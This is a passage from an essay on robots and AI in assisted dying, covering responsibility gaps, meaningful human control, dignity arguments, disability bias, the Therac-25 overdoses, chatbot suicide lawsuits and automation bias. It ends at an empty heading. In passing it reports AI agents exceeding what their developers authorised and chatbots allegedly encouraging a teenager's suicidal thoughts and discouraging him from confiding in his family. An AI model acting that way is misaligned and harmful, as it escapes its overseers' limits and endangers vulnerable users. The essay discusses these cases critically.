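Reducing the total number of wrongful deaths wouldn't be enough either. Simpson and Müller borrow an example from the philosopher James Lenman, in which 20 million people each have a 1 in 500,000 chance of dying, so about 40 will die. One policy halves everyone's risk, leaving 20 expected deaths. Another leaves only 11 but makes one million people five times more likely to die than before. Many people would object to the second policy even though it saves more lives. A robot could have the same effect if it made fewer fatal mistakes than doctors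 overall but more with patients who slur their speech or tend to say no indirectly.

Santoni de Sio and Mecacci (2021), in *Four Responsibility Gaps with Artificial Intelligence*, agree that some blameless failures are acceptable, but they think Simpson and Müller assume rather than establish that there is a settled standard of reasonable care for AI. Engineers have such a standard for building bridges, but lawyers are still arguing about what it should be for AI. The criticism is especially strong for the authorising step. A regulator could set a required reliability for finding a vein and check whether a robot achieved it, but nobody could yet do the same for assessing capacity.

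### Why one remedy isn't enough

Santoni de Sio and Mecacci also argue that "responsible" has four meanings, and that AI can create a separate gap in each. Matthias and Sparrow mainly discuss one, culpability. The table applies all four to assisted dying and adds possible remedies.

| Kind of responsibility | What it involves | How it could fail | What might help |
|---|---|---|---|
| Culpability | Deserving blame for a wrong that one intended, foresaw or could have prevented | The robot misreads a patient in a way that nobody could have predicted | Fixed software, thorough tests and clear limits on use |
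| Moral accountability | Explaining one's reasons to other people | A doctor can't tell a woman why the software found her father capable of deciding | Doctors who reach their own view before they see the software's |
| Public accountability | Public bodies explaining their decisions to citizens | A private supplier keeps the eligibility criteria secret | Published criteria and full access for investigators |
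| Active responsibility | Recognising a duty to prevent harm and acting on it | Engineers and hospital managers each assume that the others are checking for family pressure | A named person for each duty, with the time and training to do it |

This reply accepts all the premises, but holds that better design and organisation could change the facts in premises 3 and 4 about what designers and users can control. This is also why a partial remedy can disappoint. Software that explains its decisions doesn't help a doctor who has no time to read the explanation, and a new liability law may compensate a family without making anyone more careful.

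The 2025 article *Delegating Responsibilities to Intelligent Autonomous Systems* goes further, treating moral responsibility as a role that humans and artificial agents can share within a system, rather than as a trait of an individual. A robot's role might be to stop and call a nurse at any sign of doubt. This is a useful way to plan the work, but a person would still have to answer for each task the robot took over.

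### What would count as meaningful human control?

People in the weapons debate began to call for "meaningful" human control because a person can be involved without controlling much, for example by pressing a button whenever a screen prompts them to. *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (Santoni de Sio and Van den Hoven, 2018) proposed two conditions for meaningful control. Under the tracking condition, the system must respond to the relevant moral reasons of the people who design and deploy it, and to the relevant facts around it. Under the tracing condition, what the system does must always be traceable to at least one person involved in its design or operation who understands what it can do and why others may hold them responsible for it. Neither condition requires someone to operate the machine from moment to moment.

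The device in case A responds only to whether the patient starts it. A patient who has second thoughts beforehand doesn't start it, but the device may not be able to respond to a change of mind after that. The death traces back to the patient and the clinicians who assessed them. If software decides whether to unlock the device, that decision traces back to developers who may understand the program well but have never met the patient.

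In case B, the clinician can satisfy both conditions if they stay, know how the robot tends to fail and have enough time to stop it. If the clinician leaves, tracking depends on whether the robot can recognise a refusal. A patient's change of mind is surely one of the relevant facts the robot must respond to, even though the patient neither designed nor deployed it. The clinician's signature doesn't guarantee tracing, because a clinician who doesn't know that the robot mishears slurred speech doesn't understand what they have approved.

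Case C might pass the tracing test if executives and regulators understood the system thoroughly and accepted responsibility for it. They would know how it treated patients in general but nothing about the one who died. The tracking test would be much harder to pass, because the robot would have to respond to whatever would make a conscientious doctor pause, including things its designers hadn't thought of. The two conditions don't exclude case C by definition, but nobody has shown that a current system could meet them.

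### A robot that carries on

Suppose a man with terminal cancer asks for help to die. A doctor assesses him, confirms that he wants to go ahead, authorises the death and leaves for another ward. Ten minutes later, the robot asks the man whether he is ready, and he says yes. While the robot is preparing, he turns away and says, "Hang on, is Anna coming?" The software classes this as a question, not a refusal, so the robot continues, and he dies before Anna, his daughter, arrives.

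The robot should have stopped, whether the man wanted to stop or only to wait for her. The recording preserves his words, but nobody can now find out which he meant.

The man knew he could withdraw at any time, and may have thought he had just done so. A right to withdraw does little to protect a frightened or drowsy man if he has to remember a particular word, though a defence lawyer might argue that he should have used the one the staff had taught him. He had accepted a robot and some risk of a fault, but he had not agreed to die after changing his mind. He committed no crime, and it would be hard to justify reducing his family's compensation because he spoke unclearly.

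The doctor knew that the request was sound at two o'clock and that only the robot would judge what the man said after that. The doctor could probably have prevented the death by staying. Under the rules in Canada and Western Australia on confirming consent just before the death, a doctor who left early might lose the law's protection and face a homicide charge. Elsewhere, prosecutors would probably have to prove gross negligence, since the doctor honestly believed that the man still wanted to die. In a civil case, the family would usually have to show only that a reasonably careful doctor would have stayed and that this would have saved him.

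The hospital's managers knew how many patients each doctor had to cover and whether the robot had nearly made this mistake before. They could have required a clinician in the room. Whether the hospital itself could be convicted of a crime depends on the country. British courts can convict a hospital trust of corporate manslaughter for a gross failure in which senior managers played a substantial part, while German criminal law applies only to individuals. In civil law, a hospital commonly has to pay for its employees' negligence as well as its own, so it would be the obvious defendant.

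Under military law, a commander is liable for a subordinate's crime if the commander knew or should have known about it and failed to prevent or punish it. Human Rights Watch (2015) argues that most commanders of autonomous weapons would escape liability under this rule, partly because a robot can't have the state of mind that a crime requires. The same argument would help the managers, because if neither the robot nor the doctor committed a crime, there was no crime for the managers to prevent.

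Suppose the manufacturer knew from testing that the robot missed one unclear refusal in 200. If the company hid this, prosecutors would have a strong case against the people who made that decision. If it told the hospital, responsibility would, in Sparrow's view, pass to those who used the robot anyway. Human Rights Watch thinks it would usually be unreasonable to punish programmers or manufacturers for wrongs they neither intended nor foresaw. The ethics of responsibility that Obasa favours would hold the company to a stricter standard, because it could easily have foreseen that a busy hospital would leave the robot unsupervised.

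Civil law can be more demanding too. The European Union's revised Product Liability Directive applies to products that reach the market after 9 December 2026. It treats software as a product, and a family has to prove that a defect caused the death, but not that the manufacturer was careless. If the technology is too complex for them to prove this without excessive difficulty, a court can presume it. The directive's preamble says that a manufacturer who designs a product able to behave unexpectedly should remain liable for the harm this causes. For compensation, that largely closes the gap Matthias described. Manufacturers still have a defence if nobody could have discovered the defect given the scientific knowledge of the time, although member states can limit it.

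The regulator saw the trial results before approving the robot. It could have required a clinician at the bedside, or withdrawn approval after earlier incidents. Simpson and Müller think public authorities share the blame when they fail to regulate such machines. But officials rarely face prosecution for a bad approval, and many countries make regulators hard to sue, so a public inquiry is more likely than a court case.

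In most versions of this story, at least one person is to blame. There is a true gap in responsibility only if the tests were thorough, the doctor followed a reasonable rule and the robot failed in a way nobody could have expected. That would be hard to claim about "hang on", a phrase so common that any competent developer would have tested it. The more likely problem is that everyone can blame someone else. The doctor followed the hospital's policy, the hospital relied on the regulator's approval, the regulator relied on the company's tests, and the company had put a warning in the manual. A doctor at the bedside might also have misheard the man without being grossly negligent, but Anna would have known whom to ask about it.

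### Does a new category change who is responsible?

Battisti's claim that AIAS is a category of its own rests partly on who is responsible for the death. In euthanasia, a doctor is responsible for the act that causes death, while in assisted suicide, the helper is responsible only for helping. If an AI system delivers the drug, the patient has asked for the death but hasn't carried it out, and the system that carried it out can't be held responsible.

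However, this difference could be a reason for caution. If Anna's father had withdrawn his request, his death wasn't a suicide, and calling it AIAS would suggest that he was responsible for it. A legislature that adopted the category would have to say who is responsible for the performing step in place of the doctor. It could name the clinician who authorised the death, the hospital or the manufacturer, but it shouldn't leave people to infer the answer from the word "suicide".

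### Would compensation be enough?

Compensation doesn't always require blame. Simpson and Müller give the example of a company that sells a malaria drug knowing that it makes a few people hallucinate. The company may owe those people compensation even if it was right to sell the drug. New Zealand pays for many injuries caused by medical treatment without requiring patients to prove fault. A similar fund for robot-assisted deaths could spare families years in court.

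Compensation is a weak deterrent in this setting because courts often base it on the income or support that the family has lost, which may be very little if the person was terminally ill and no longer working. A manufacturer could treat the occasional payment as a running cost. A large fixed sum would give it more reason to be careful, if the manufacturer, not the taxpayer, had to pay it.

If a fund paid Anna and closed the file, she also wouldn't learn why the robot carried on, and nobody would learn whether the company had ignored a warning or whether the same fault might kill someone else. The fund should pay her promptly, before anyone has established fault, and investigators should then examine the death while the hospital keeps the robot out of use. If they find that nobody could reasonably have prevented it, compensation and a full explanation may be all she can fairly ask for. If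 they find that a manager had read about two earlier failures and done nothing, she should also be able to see that manager in court.

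## Is it wrong in itself for a machine to end a life?

Suppose that engineers and lawyers had solved the problems described so far. The robot recognises every refusal, it never authorises a death for someone who doesn't qualify, and the hospital's medical director is accountable for everything it does. Some people would still think it wrong to let the robot end a life. Rosert and Sauer, in *Prohibiting Autonomous Weapons*, want opponents of autonomous weapons to lead with a similar objection. They point out that campaigners who object only because the weapons can't tell civilians from combatants would have to accept weapons that could. Likewise, anyone who opposes case C only because software judges capacity badly would have to accept it once the software improved.

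### The argument from dignity

In 2012 the philosopher Peter Asaro argued that nobody should let an automated system decide to take a human life, even if it could follow the laws of war. Amanda Sharkey explains his reasoning in *Autonomous weapons systems, killer robots and human dignity* (2019). Unlike the rules of chess, the laws of war need interpretation. Justice also requires people to consider the evidence, think about other interpretations and reach an informed opinion before they kill. If a machine replaces that deliberation, nobody has fulfilled this duty, however good the results are.

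Christof Heyns made a related case in 2013, in a report to the UN Human Rights Council that called for national moratoria on these weapons. He thought machines lacked common sense and couldn't understand the intentions behind people's actions. In later work he argued that even if machines overcame these limits, people shouldn't use them without meaningful human control. In his view, the person targeted becomes an object to destroy, with no chance of appealing to an attacker's humanity. He thought the people on whose behalf the machine kills also lose dignity, because they give up a moral decision they should make themselves. He extended the point beyond war. ICRC's *Autonomous weapon systems* (2018), a blog post, quotes him as calling the use of unmanned systems for force in law enforcement an "affront to human dignity".

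Heyns and Asaro object on partly different grounds. One objection is about the rights of the person who dies, who can't appeal to a machine for mercy. The other is about the duty of whoever does the killing to base it on human judgement. A person can often waive their own rights, but they can't usually release other people from duties owed to everyone.

Both complaints are mainly about the decision. *Non-conscious on conscious violence* argues that we owe it to people not to let a machine decide to kill them. Heyns (2017) observes that armed drones already let people be physically absent when force is used, and that autonomous weapons let them be "psychologically" absent as well, because nobody makes the decision at that moment. In case B, a clinician who authorises the death and stays is present in both ways. A clinician who signs and leaves has made a decision about this patient, but isn't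 there to reconsider it when the robot acts. In case C, no clinician has made any decision about the patient.

### Does dignity single out machines?

The German philosopher Dieter Birnbacher accepts that autonomous weapons carry serious risks, but he doubts that dignity explains what is special about them. He complains that writers use the word for the whole of morality, or just to express revulsion. In his view, dignity belongs to individuals and gives them a few basic rights, including freedom from severe humiliation, a minimum of free decision, help in severe need and relief of suffering. It also gives them a right not to be used merely as a means to others' ends, by which he means used without consent and with severe harm or the risk of it. Living in dread of autonomous weapons may make civilians suffer enough to violate their dignity, but missiles and remotely piloted drones can cause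 the same dread. Birnbacher doesn't accept that a machine's decision to kill is demeaning in itself.

An artillery shell can't recognise anyone's humanity either, and armies have used artillery for centuries. *Lethal autonomous weapon systems and respect for human dignity* therefore sets a test for those who want a ban on grounds of dignity. They have to name a property that all autonomous weapons have, that no other weapons have, and that is always inconsistent with dignity, and they have struggled to agree on one.

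The most obvious reason it might be wrong in itself is that the machine chooses. Robert Sparrow, who also made the argument about responsibility, defends a similar view in *Robots and Respect*. He grants that the case for autonomous targeting in restricted settings is stronger than critics usually admit, but still thinks such targeting is ethically wrong in some way, because soldiers owe even their enemies a kind of respect. Ryan Jenkins and Duncan Purves replied that using accepted weapons shows no more respect than using autonomous ones, and that if a machine would kill fewer civilians, sending it might be the respectful choice. In his rejoinder, *Robots as "Evil Means"?* (2016), Sparrow considers whether some weapons are wrong in themselves. He notes that a weapon's inability to distinguish civilians from soldiers isn't enough to make it wrong in itself, since an army can lay even anti-personnel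 mines in a marked and fenced field.

Sharkey thinks autonomous weapons violate dignity, but that other weapons do too, and that people mean too many things by "dignity" for the concept on its own to support a ban. She points out that many people see a right to euthanasia as an expression of human dignity, while others see it as an affront to it.

Birnbacher's list offers little support for a ban on robots in assisted dying. A robot that helped a willing patient die would relieve suffering, carry out a free decision and act with consent. The patient might still feel humiliated if the hospital offered no alternative, so the list does support a right to refuse the robot.

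### Can a patient waive their dignity?

A soldier killed by a machine may have been wronged because the machine can't grasp what a life is. It is hard to say the same of a patient who understood what the robot was and chose it anyway. The patient's consent therefore answers most of the argument from the patient's rights, unless dignity is something that nobody can waive.

Immanuel Kant thought it was wrong to end one's own life to escape suffering. In the *Groundwork of the Metaphysics of Morals* (1785), he distinguishes price from dignity. People can exchange something that has a price for something of equal value, but a person has dignity, and nothing is equivalent to a person. Kant argued that someone who ends their life to escape suffering uses a person merely as a means of keeping their condition tolerable. They must respect humanity in themselves as much as in anyone else, so on this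 view their consent can't make the act right.

David Velleman defended a modern version of the Kantian argument in 1999. He argues that what is good for a person matters only because the person matters, so it makes no sense to destroy the person for the sake of their own good. In his view, people have authority over their interests, but their worth isn't one of them, and they can't give it up. He allows that death may be justified when someone can no longer live with dignity, for example because pain has overwhelmed them. A strict Kantian would reject that exception.

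Some courts have also held that consent doesn't settle questions of dignity. In 1995 France's highest administrative court upheld a town's ban on a show in which people threw Manuel Wackenheim, a man with dwarfism. He wore protective clothing and had agreed to take part. The court held that the show violated human dignity, but Wackenheim protested that the ban had put him out of work, which he said was the real indignity.

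His protest is close to the opposing view, that a large part of a person's dignity is their authority to direct their own life. On this view, the insult is overruling a competent adult who has thought carefully about how to die. A Kantian would answer that this authority comes from a capacity for reason, which death destroys. But a woman with a few weeks to live will soon lose that capacity whatever she does, and she can choose the day without treating that capacity as worthless. The opposing view seems more plausible for patients like her than for someone who might live for decades.

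Kant's argument applies to doctors as well as machines, so anyone who accepts it has to reject a doctor's help too. Someone who objects only to the robot would have to hold that patients may give up their lives but must leave the decision to a human being.

People can't always waive a duty owed to them. A defendant can plead guilty and accept prison, but can't agree to let a coin toss determine the length of the sentence, because the judge owes a proper judgement to the public as well as to the defendant. Asaro's duty may work the same way. If so, a health service would owe every applicant a human decision, even those who would happily do without one.

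A defender of case C could reply that the patient is a human who has already deliberated. Nobody on a battlefield deliberates about their own death and then asks for it. The patient's deliberation might be enough under the German constitutional court's reasoning, which bases the right on the individual's will alone. But somebody still has to decide whether the patient's will is free and competent, and Asaro's duty would presumably cover that decision too.

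This is the best form of the dignity argument against case C, and it does not apply to case B as long as the clinician really deliberates. Its weakness is the premise that a human decision would matter even if the machine never made a mistake. People who already think a community should never end a life unless one of its members has judged the case will find the argument convincing, but others may see the human decision as a formality, and a harmful one if it delays relief.

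### Acting for the right reasons

Purves, Jenkins and Bradley Strawser proposed a different objection in 2015, about the reasons for which a killer acts. Their argument goes roughly like this:

1. It matters morally whether someone who kills does so for the right reasons, as well as whether they kill the right person.
2. To act for a reason, an agent must be able to take something as a reason, which requires attitudes such as beliefs or desires.
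3. A machine has no such attitudes.
4. So a machine can't kill for the right reasons, even when it makes exactly the choice that a good person would make.

They support the first step with examples of human soldiers. One is a racist who joins the army to kill people of the enemy's race, but who only ever kills lawful targets. Another follows orders perfectly but is unmoved by any moral consideration. Many people would object to sending either of them to fight. An army may accept that it can't screen out every such recruit, but a policy of recruiting large numbers of them would be much worse, and deploying autonomous weapons resembles that policy. The three philosophers think there is always a serious reason against using these weapons, but that fewer mistakes could outweigh it.

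*Autonomous weapon systems and acting for the right reasons* rejects the argument as a matter of principle. *Should Autonomous Weapons Need a Reason to Kill?* (2022) compares the machine with real soldiers, who often fall short of the ideal. It may be better to send a machine that can't act for a bad reason than troops who will probably act for a good one. Doctors can have bad reasons too. A tired doctor might approve a difficult patient's request to die just to be rid of them, whereas a robot wouldn't find any patient difficult. But the designers' motives could still affect what the robot does, for example if a company set loose criteria to increase sales.

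A simpler reply for cases A and B is that the device needs no reasons because the people using it have them. *The Moral Case for the Development of Autonomous Weapon Systems* (Blog of the APA, 2022) argues that military robots "inherit their goals from us", and cites the view that morality is a property of the whole system and not only of its machine parts. In case B, the patient wants an end to suffering, and the clinician has talked with the patient and wants to respect the patient's decision. A syringe doesn't need reasons of its own, and a robot that only carries out that decision doesn't obviously need them either.

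In case C, the designers have reasons for approving patients of a certain kind, but they don't know about this patient, so only the patient has reasons about this particular death. Those reasons may be enough if the helper only has to respect a competent choice. But Dutch law also requires a doctor to be convinced that the patient is suffering unbearably with no prospect of improvement. If a robot makes that judgment instead, nobody has been convinced, even if its output is correct.

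### Dying in company

Many people object to a robot at a deathbed because it doesn't care about the patient. Care ethics, an approach to moral philosophy that starts from relationships and how people respond to each other's needs, gives this objection a good deal of weight. A nurse may realise that a man who keeps joking is frightened, and stay after her shift because she has grown fond of him. A robot might detect the fear in his voice and say something suitable, but it wouldn't be moved by him. *Robotic technology for palliative and supportive care* (Nwosu, Sturgeon and colleagues, 2019) lists the lack of genuine emotion among robots' weaknesses and says it may contribute to fear and distrust. It also reports a fear that robots will replace contact with families and staff.

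Designers could make the robot appear to grieve. This would comfort some patients, but only if they believed the grief was real, and misleading someone in the last hour of their life would be a poor way to treat them. A robot that was honest about being a machine could still be useful and polite.

Not every patient wants to be understood, though. Nwosu and colleagues note that some people may prefer a robot for personal care because it is more private or less embarrassing. Tamir cites an argument that a neutral robot may sometimes protect a patient's dignity better than a human carer, and adds that a robot doesn't become irritated when someone with a failing memory repeats a question. A patient can understand what care is and still want few or no other people present at death. A man who has needed strangers to wash him for three years might want only his wife in the room. Another patient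 might want to perform the final act alone, for which a simple device would be enough.

As Tonkens says, a robot also doesn't keep relatives out, but it might reduce the attention patients get from staff. Tamir describes research by James Wright at a Japanese nursing home that was trying out care robots. The robots failed to save labour, and staff spent some of their former time with residents dealing with the machines. This was a single home, and its robots weren't built for assisted dying, but a nurse who is watching a screen at the bedside gives the patient less attention.

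Consent answers most of this objection if the patient really has a choice. Someone who accepts the robot because the ward has no nurse to spare hasn't expressed a preference for robots. Consent also can't resolve Jones's worry about lost empathy, which the philosopher Shannon Vallor, cited by Tamir, also raises about carers. That loss would affect the carers and their later patients, who haven't consented to it.

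### What would people accept?

*Moral psychological exploration of the asymmetry effect in AI-assisted euthanasia decisions* (Laakasuo, Kunnari and colleagues, 2025) reports eight experiments with 5,837 participants in total. Most of the experiments used a story about a patient who had been in a coma since an accident and would probably never wake. Participants approved less of switching off life support when an AI system or robot made the decision than when a human doctor did. They also approved less when the AI only recommended it and a human decided. The unconscious patient hadn't asked for anything, and withdrawing treatment isn't assisted dying as defined here, although the University of Turku's summary of the research, *People accept euthanasia decisions made by AIs less*, describes the decisions as euthanasia.

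Only one of the experiments was about a patient who asked to die. Its 830 participants read about an older person with a terminal illness who was struggling to breathe and repeatedly asked a human or robot doctor for help. In different versions, the doctor withheld treatment, withdrew it, gave risky treatment to relieve the suffering, or deliberately caused the death. Participants preferred the human by about 0.4 points on a seven-point scale. The difference was small enough to be due to chance when the doctor withdrew treatment, but participants clearly approved less of the robot when the doctor deliberately caused the death, even though the patient had asked to die.

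According to the paper's abstract, the preference for humans disappeared in active euthanasia, but these results don't support that. The exception for withdrawing treatment is also uncertain, because the preference didn't vary significantly between the four versions. The safest reading is that a request doesn't remove people's reluctance to let a robot do this, but the reluctance is modest.

Some of that reluctance seems to be about mistakes. In another experiment, participants approved about equally of a human and a robot doctor switching off life support when they read that the doctor was highly competent. In the last experiment, participants slightly preferred an AI system that could explain its decisions, but about 12 percentage points more accuracy would have made up for an inability to explain them. If people believed that killing by machine was wrong in itself, better performance shouldn't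 have reassured them this much. Still, both experiments were about the patient in a coma.

The evidence from clinicians is thinner. Laakasuo and colleagues describe a 2022 interview study of 30 physicians' views on medical AI. The physicians wanted to keep the final decision and were unwilling to accept decisions whose reasons they couldn't understand. Tamir cites a review which found that nursing staff welcomed care robots' help with heavy physical work but had mixed feelings about robots doing social tasks. Nwosu and colleagues, drawing partly on a discussion among 15 people, five of them members of the public, asked whether a robot should obey an instruction to help with euthanasia. They noted that a robot that refused might lose its user's trust.

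No published survey seems to have asked people requesting an assisted death whether they would accept a machine. Their answers could be quite different from those of healthy volunteers reading a story set in 2051.

### Which lives count as worth living?

Disability scholars and campaigners argue that the criteria for assisted dying may themselves be prejudiced, which would be a problem even if software applied them perfectly. Where the law requires unbearable suffering or a serious decline, an assessor has to judge the patient's quality of life. Engineers might train software on doctors' past judgements. In a 2021 survey of 714 American physicians by Lisa Iezzoni and colleagues, 82% said that people with significant disabilities have a worse quality of life than other people. Disabled people often disagree. When Gary Albrecht and Patrick Devlieger interviewed 153 people with disabilities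 for a 1999 study, 54% of those with serious disabilities called their quality of life excellent or good. Software that reproduced the physicians' view would treat a wish to die as more reasonable when it came from a disabled person.

Campaigners already see this happening without machines. If a healthy young man says he wants to die, people try to talk him out of it, but if he uses a wheelchair, some of them may find his wish understandable. In 2021 Canada extended assisted dying to people with a serious illness or disability whose death isn't reasonably foreseeable. In 2025 the UN Committee on the Rights of Persons with Disabilities recommended that Canada repeal the extension.

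Other disabled people want access to assisted dying and find it insulting to be told that they need protection from their own decisions. The paralysed woman in the Italian case wanted help because her disability stopped her from doing what another patient could do alone. Software also doesn't have to rate anyone's life, since it could record what the patient says about their own suffering or, under a rule like Germany's, check only that the choice was free. Auditors could test the software for bias by submitting the same case twice, changing only the disability, and seeing whether the result changed. This test is harder to run on a doctor, who would probably recognise the repeated case.

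An audit like this would expose bias in how the software applied the law, but not a judgement contained in the law. If only people who are ill or disabled can qualify, a machine that applied the law perfectly would still enforce that distinction, and so would a doctor. Removing the condition would end the distinction but also make assisted dying available to many more people.

Consent answers this objection less well than the others, because a low rating can influence the request. Suppose a woman who was paralysed two months ago learns that software has predicted her future quality of life as three out of ten. She hasn't yet found out what equipment she can get, whether she can work, or how other people manage. If she then asks to die, she may be competent, sincere and under no pressure from anyone, but relying on a figure that many people with the same injury would dispute. A clinician could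 do similar damage with a careless remark. The hospital could keep such scores out of the assessment and, before anyone considers her request, arrange for her to meet people who have lived with paralysis for years.

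## How could it fail, and would human supervision prevent it?

Unlike the robot assumed in the objections from dignity, real machines make mistakes, and the people around them can make things worse. The usual remedy is to have a human approve the machine's decisions. How well that protects patients depends on what has gone wrong and how carefully the human checks.

### What could go wrong?

The simplest failure is a fault in the software or a sensor. A microphone might miss a quiet "no", or a program might treat a remark meant for a nurse as the answer to its question. *Ethical framework of assistive devices* (Mansouri, Goher and Hosseini, 2017), a review of robots for older people, warns that even a negligible programming error could be fatal.

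Poor judgement in the authorising step could do more damage, because every hospital that used the software would repeat the same mistakes. If the software misjudged people who speak slowly after a stroke, each hospital might see only one or two such patients a year and not notice the error.

Outsiders could break into the system to alter records, disable the device or find out who had asked to die. Medical devices already have security flaws. In 2017 the FDA approved a software update to fix flaws in about 465,000 American pacemakers, although nobody had reported a patient harmed by them. Even without an intruder, a system could exceed what its developers had authorised, as AI agents did in 2026.

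Relatives can cause a wrongful death even if the machine works as designed. Software that interviews a patient through a tablet at home can't easily tell who else is in the room or what they said before the interview began.

Institutions may have a financial interest too. In 2020 Canada's Parliamentary Budget Officer estimated that assisted dying, including a planned extension, would reduce provincial health spending by about 149 million Canadian dollars in 2021. That was less than 0.1% of the provinces' health budgets, and the office said nobody should treat the estimate as a reason to promote assisted dying. But even without sinister intent, a hospital could fund the robot promptly and leave patients waiting months for a home carer.

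Staff can also raise assisted dying inappropriately. In 2022 Canada's veterans department confirmed that an employee had done so with several veterans. A department can investigate one employee, but a badly chosen prompt in a widely used program could suggest assisted dying to thousands of people. Jones calls for protection against discrimination and continuing public accountability, which would at least make it easier to find out who was receiving these suggestions.

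### The Therac-25 accidents

Between June 1985 and January 1987, the Therac-25, a cancer radiation machine made by Atomic Energy of Canada Limited, gave massive overdoses to six patients at four hospitals, though only eleven of the machines existed. Leveson and Turner (1993) reconstructed how this happened in *An Investigation of the Therac-25 Accidents*.

The Therac-25 could treat patients with electrons or X-rays. X-ray treatment needed an electron beam about 100 times stronger, which struck a target and passed through a filter before reaching the patient. A turntable moved the right equipment into the beam for each treatment. If the strong beam came on with the turntable in the wrong position, the patient could receive an enormous dose.

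An earlier model, the Therac-20, had independent circuits and mechanical locks to prevent this. AECL left many of them out of the Therac-25 and relied on software to check the turntable.

In March 1986 a man arrived at a cancer centre in Tyler, Texas, for his ninth treatment. The operator typed "x" for X-rays out of habit, noticed the mistake, changed it to "e" for electrons and quickly pressed return through the other entries. The software let the treatment start before it had fully applied the correction. The machine then stopped and displayed "Malfunction 54", which the manual didn't explain. It also displayed a reading that suggested the man had received far too little radiation. The operator pressed the key to proceed, as she usually did after a pause.

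The man was in a shielded room. Its intercom was broken and its video monitor was unplugged, so the operator couldn't tell that he was hurt and trying to get up until he pounded on the door. Later simulations suggested that he had received between 16,500 and 25,000 rads (a unit of absorbed radiation) in less than a second. A typical treatment is about 200 rads. He died five months later from complications of the overdose.

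On 11 April the same operator made and corrected the same typing mistake with another patient. He died three weeks later.

### Why were staff and the manufacturer slow to believe it?

The first known victim, a woman treated in Marietta, Georgia, in June 1985, told the technician at once, "You burned me." The technician replied that this wasn't possible. An operator involved in one of the accidents later testified that her training had led her to believe the machine had so many safety mechanisms that it was virtually impossible to overdose a patient.

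The machine also often stopped for harmless reasons. A therapist at one clinic reported about 40 dose-rate faults on some days. Staff could restart it by pressing one key, up to five times in a row, and they learned to do so without much thought.

In its 1983 safety analysis, AECL excluded programming errors, yet put the probability of the computer selecting the wrong mode at four in a billion without justifying the figure. After an overdose in Hamilton, Ontario, in July 1985, AECL couldn't reproduce the fault. It suspected a faulty switch, modified the machine, and claimed the changes had made it at least 100,000 times safer.

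Staff at a hospital in Yakima, Washington, believed that figure. When a patient there developed a striped burn in December 1985, they investigated whether her heating pad had caused it. AECL sent the hospital two pages of reasons why the machine couldn't be responsible, and said there had apparently been no similar injuries. By then AECL knew about Hamilton, and the woman in Marietta had sued the company. The hospital physicist at Tyler says AECL told him much the same after the March accident.

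That physicist, Fritz Hager, found the cause by working with the operator, who remembered exactly what she had typed. The overdose happened only if someone edited the prescription quickly. AECL's engineer couldn't reproduce it until Hager explained how fast to type.

In January 1987 a different software fault led to another overdose at Yakima. A counter returned to zero on every 256th pass, and the program then skipped its check of the turntable. AECL did not announce hardware protection independent of the software until after this accident. Leveson and Turner conclude that fixing each flaw as it appeared had not made the machine safe, and that its users had found the problems and forced AECL to respond.

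The Therac-20 contained the same software fault that killed the patients at Tyler, but nobody was hurt by the Therac-20. At the University of Chicago, the fault only blew fuses, usually when new students made unusual corrections at the keyboard. This is strong evidence for building protection that doesn't depend on the software being right.

Thirty years later, Leveson wrote in *The Therac-25* (2017) that engineers still often replaced such protection with software, and that people still seemed to trust a calculated number more than experience. Anyone who offers a hospital a robot and claims it has a one-in-a-billion chance of acting without consent should have to show how that figure accounts for software errors.

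Errors would be even harder to notice in assisted dying, because a wrongful authorisation would produce the death that the hospital expected. Doctors at Marietta and Tyler could see that something had gone wrong because the patients had burns and could describe what they had felt.

### Which deaths have people linked to AI?

Tuovinen, in *Death by AI*, a 2025 conference paper, searched three public databases for fatal or potentially fatal incidents and sorted them into five groups:

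- robots, including self-driving cars and weapons
- essential services, such as systems that rank patients for transplants
- hazardous guidance, such as dangerous directions from a navigation app
- recommendations, mainly by social media algorithms
- conversational agents, which are chatbots that act as companions

Robots were the largest group, with more than 50 incidents. Well over 30 were fatal crashes involving self-driving cars, mostly Teslas, but it was often unclear whether the car had been driving itself. Some of the other robots had no AI. The databases also rely heavily on news reports, and one person sorted all the incidents, so the totals can't show how dangerous AI is or which kind is worst.

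The study is more useful for showing that a system can contribute to a death without touching anyone. Tuovinen found two cases in which people suspected that conversations with a chatbot had driven someone to suicide, and noted that academic writing on AI and death paid little attention to such influence.

In October 2024 Megan Garcia sued Character.AI, which runs companion chatbots, after the death of her 14-year-old son. She alleged that a chatbot had drawn him into a harmful emotional relationship and contributed to his suicide. In May 2025 a federal judge allowed most of her claims to proceed. In January 2026 Character.AI and Google, also a defendant, agreed to settle with her and several other families who had sued, so no court decided whether the chatbot had caused her son's death.

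In August 2025 the parents of a 16-year-old Californian, Adam Raine, sued OpenAI. They alleged that ChatGPT had encouraged their son's suicidal thoughts and discouraged him from confiding in his family. OpenAI denied responsibility, saying that he had broken its terms of use and that the chatbot had directed him to seek help more than 100 times.

Lawsuits alleging that chatbots contributed to suicides matter to assisted dying because they concern how a wish to die develops, although these were not assisted deaths and a lawsuit doesn't prove what caused a suicide. Someone might talk to a companion chatbot every night for a year before asking for an assisted death. A robot assessing the request might find it calm, consistent and free of pressure from relatives, and never ask about the chatbot. A clinician could also miss the chatbot use unless assessors routinely asked which AI systems a patient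 had been talking to.

### Would a human approver catch the mistake?

Experiments on automation bias, or trusting a machine too readily, suggest that clinicians would miss many errors. In a 2023 study, Thomas Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to assess 50 mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI system. The researchers had deliberately made some of them wrong. The least experienced radiologists got about 80% of cases right when the suggestion was right, but 20% when it was wrong. For the most experienced, accuracy fell from 82% to 45%.

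Explanations may not help much either. Sarah Jabbour and colleagues (2023) gave 457 American hospital clinicians written cases of patients with breathing failure. Without AI, the clinicians' diagnoses were 73% accurate. Advice from a systematically biased AI model reduced accuracy by about 11 percentage points. When the model also highlighted the parts of the X-ray it had relied on, accuracy still fell by about nine points, and the difference between the two drops could easily have been due to chance.

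Forming an opinion before seeing a computer's advice offers some protection against its errors. In 2014 Kate Goddard and colleagues had 26 British GPs choose a prescription for each of 20 invented patients, then showed them a computer's advice and let them change their answers. The advice raised their overall accuracy from about 50% to 58%, but in 5% of cases a GP switched from a right answer to a wrong one.

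None of these studies tested decisions about assisted dying. Clinicians might take much more care over a real death than over an invented prescription. On the other hand, the radiologists had an image they could check. A clinician who disagrees with software about whether a depressed patient is capable of deciding to die has no evidence that definite, and might find it harder to reject a confident verdict.

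### Do people behave worse when a machine does the work?

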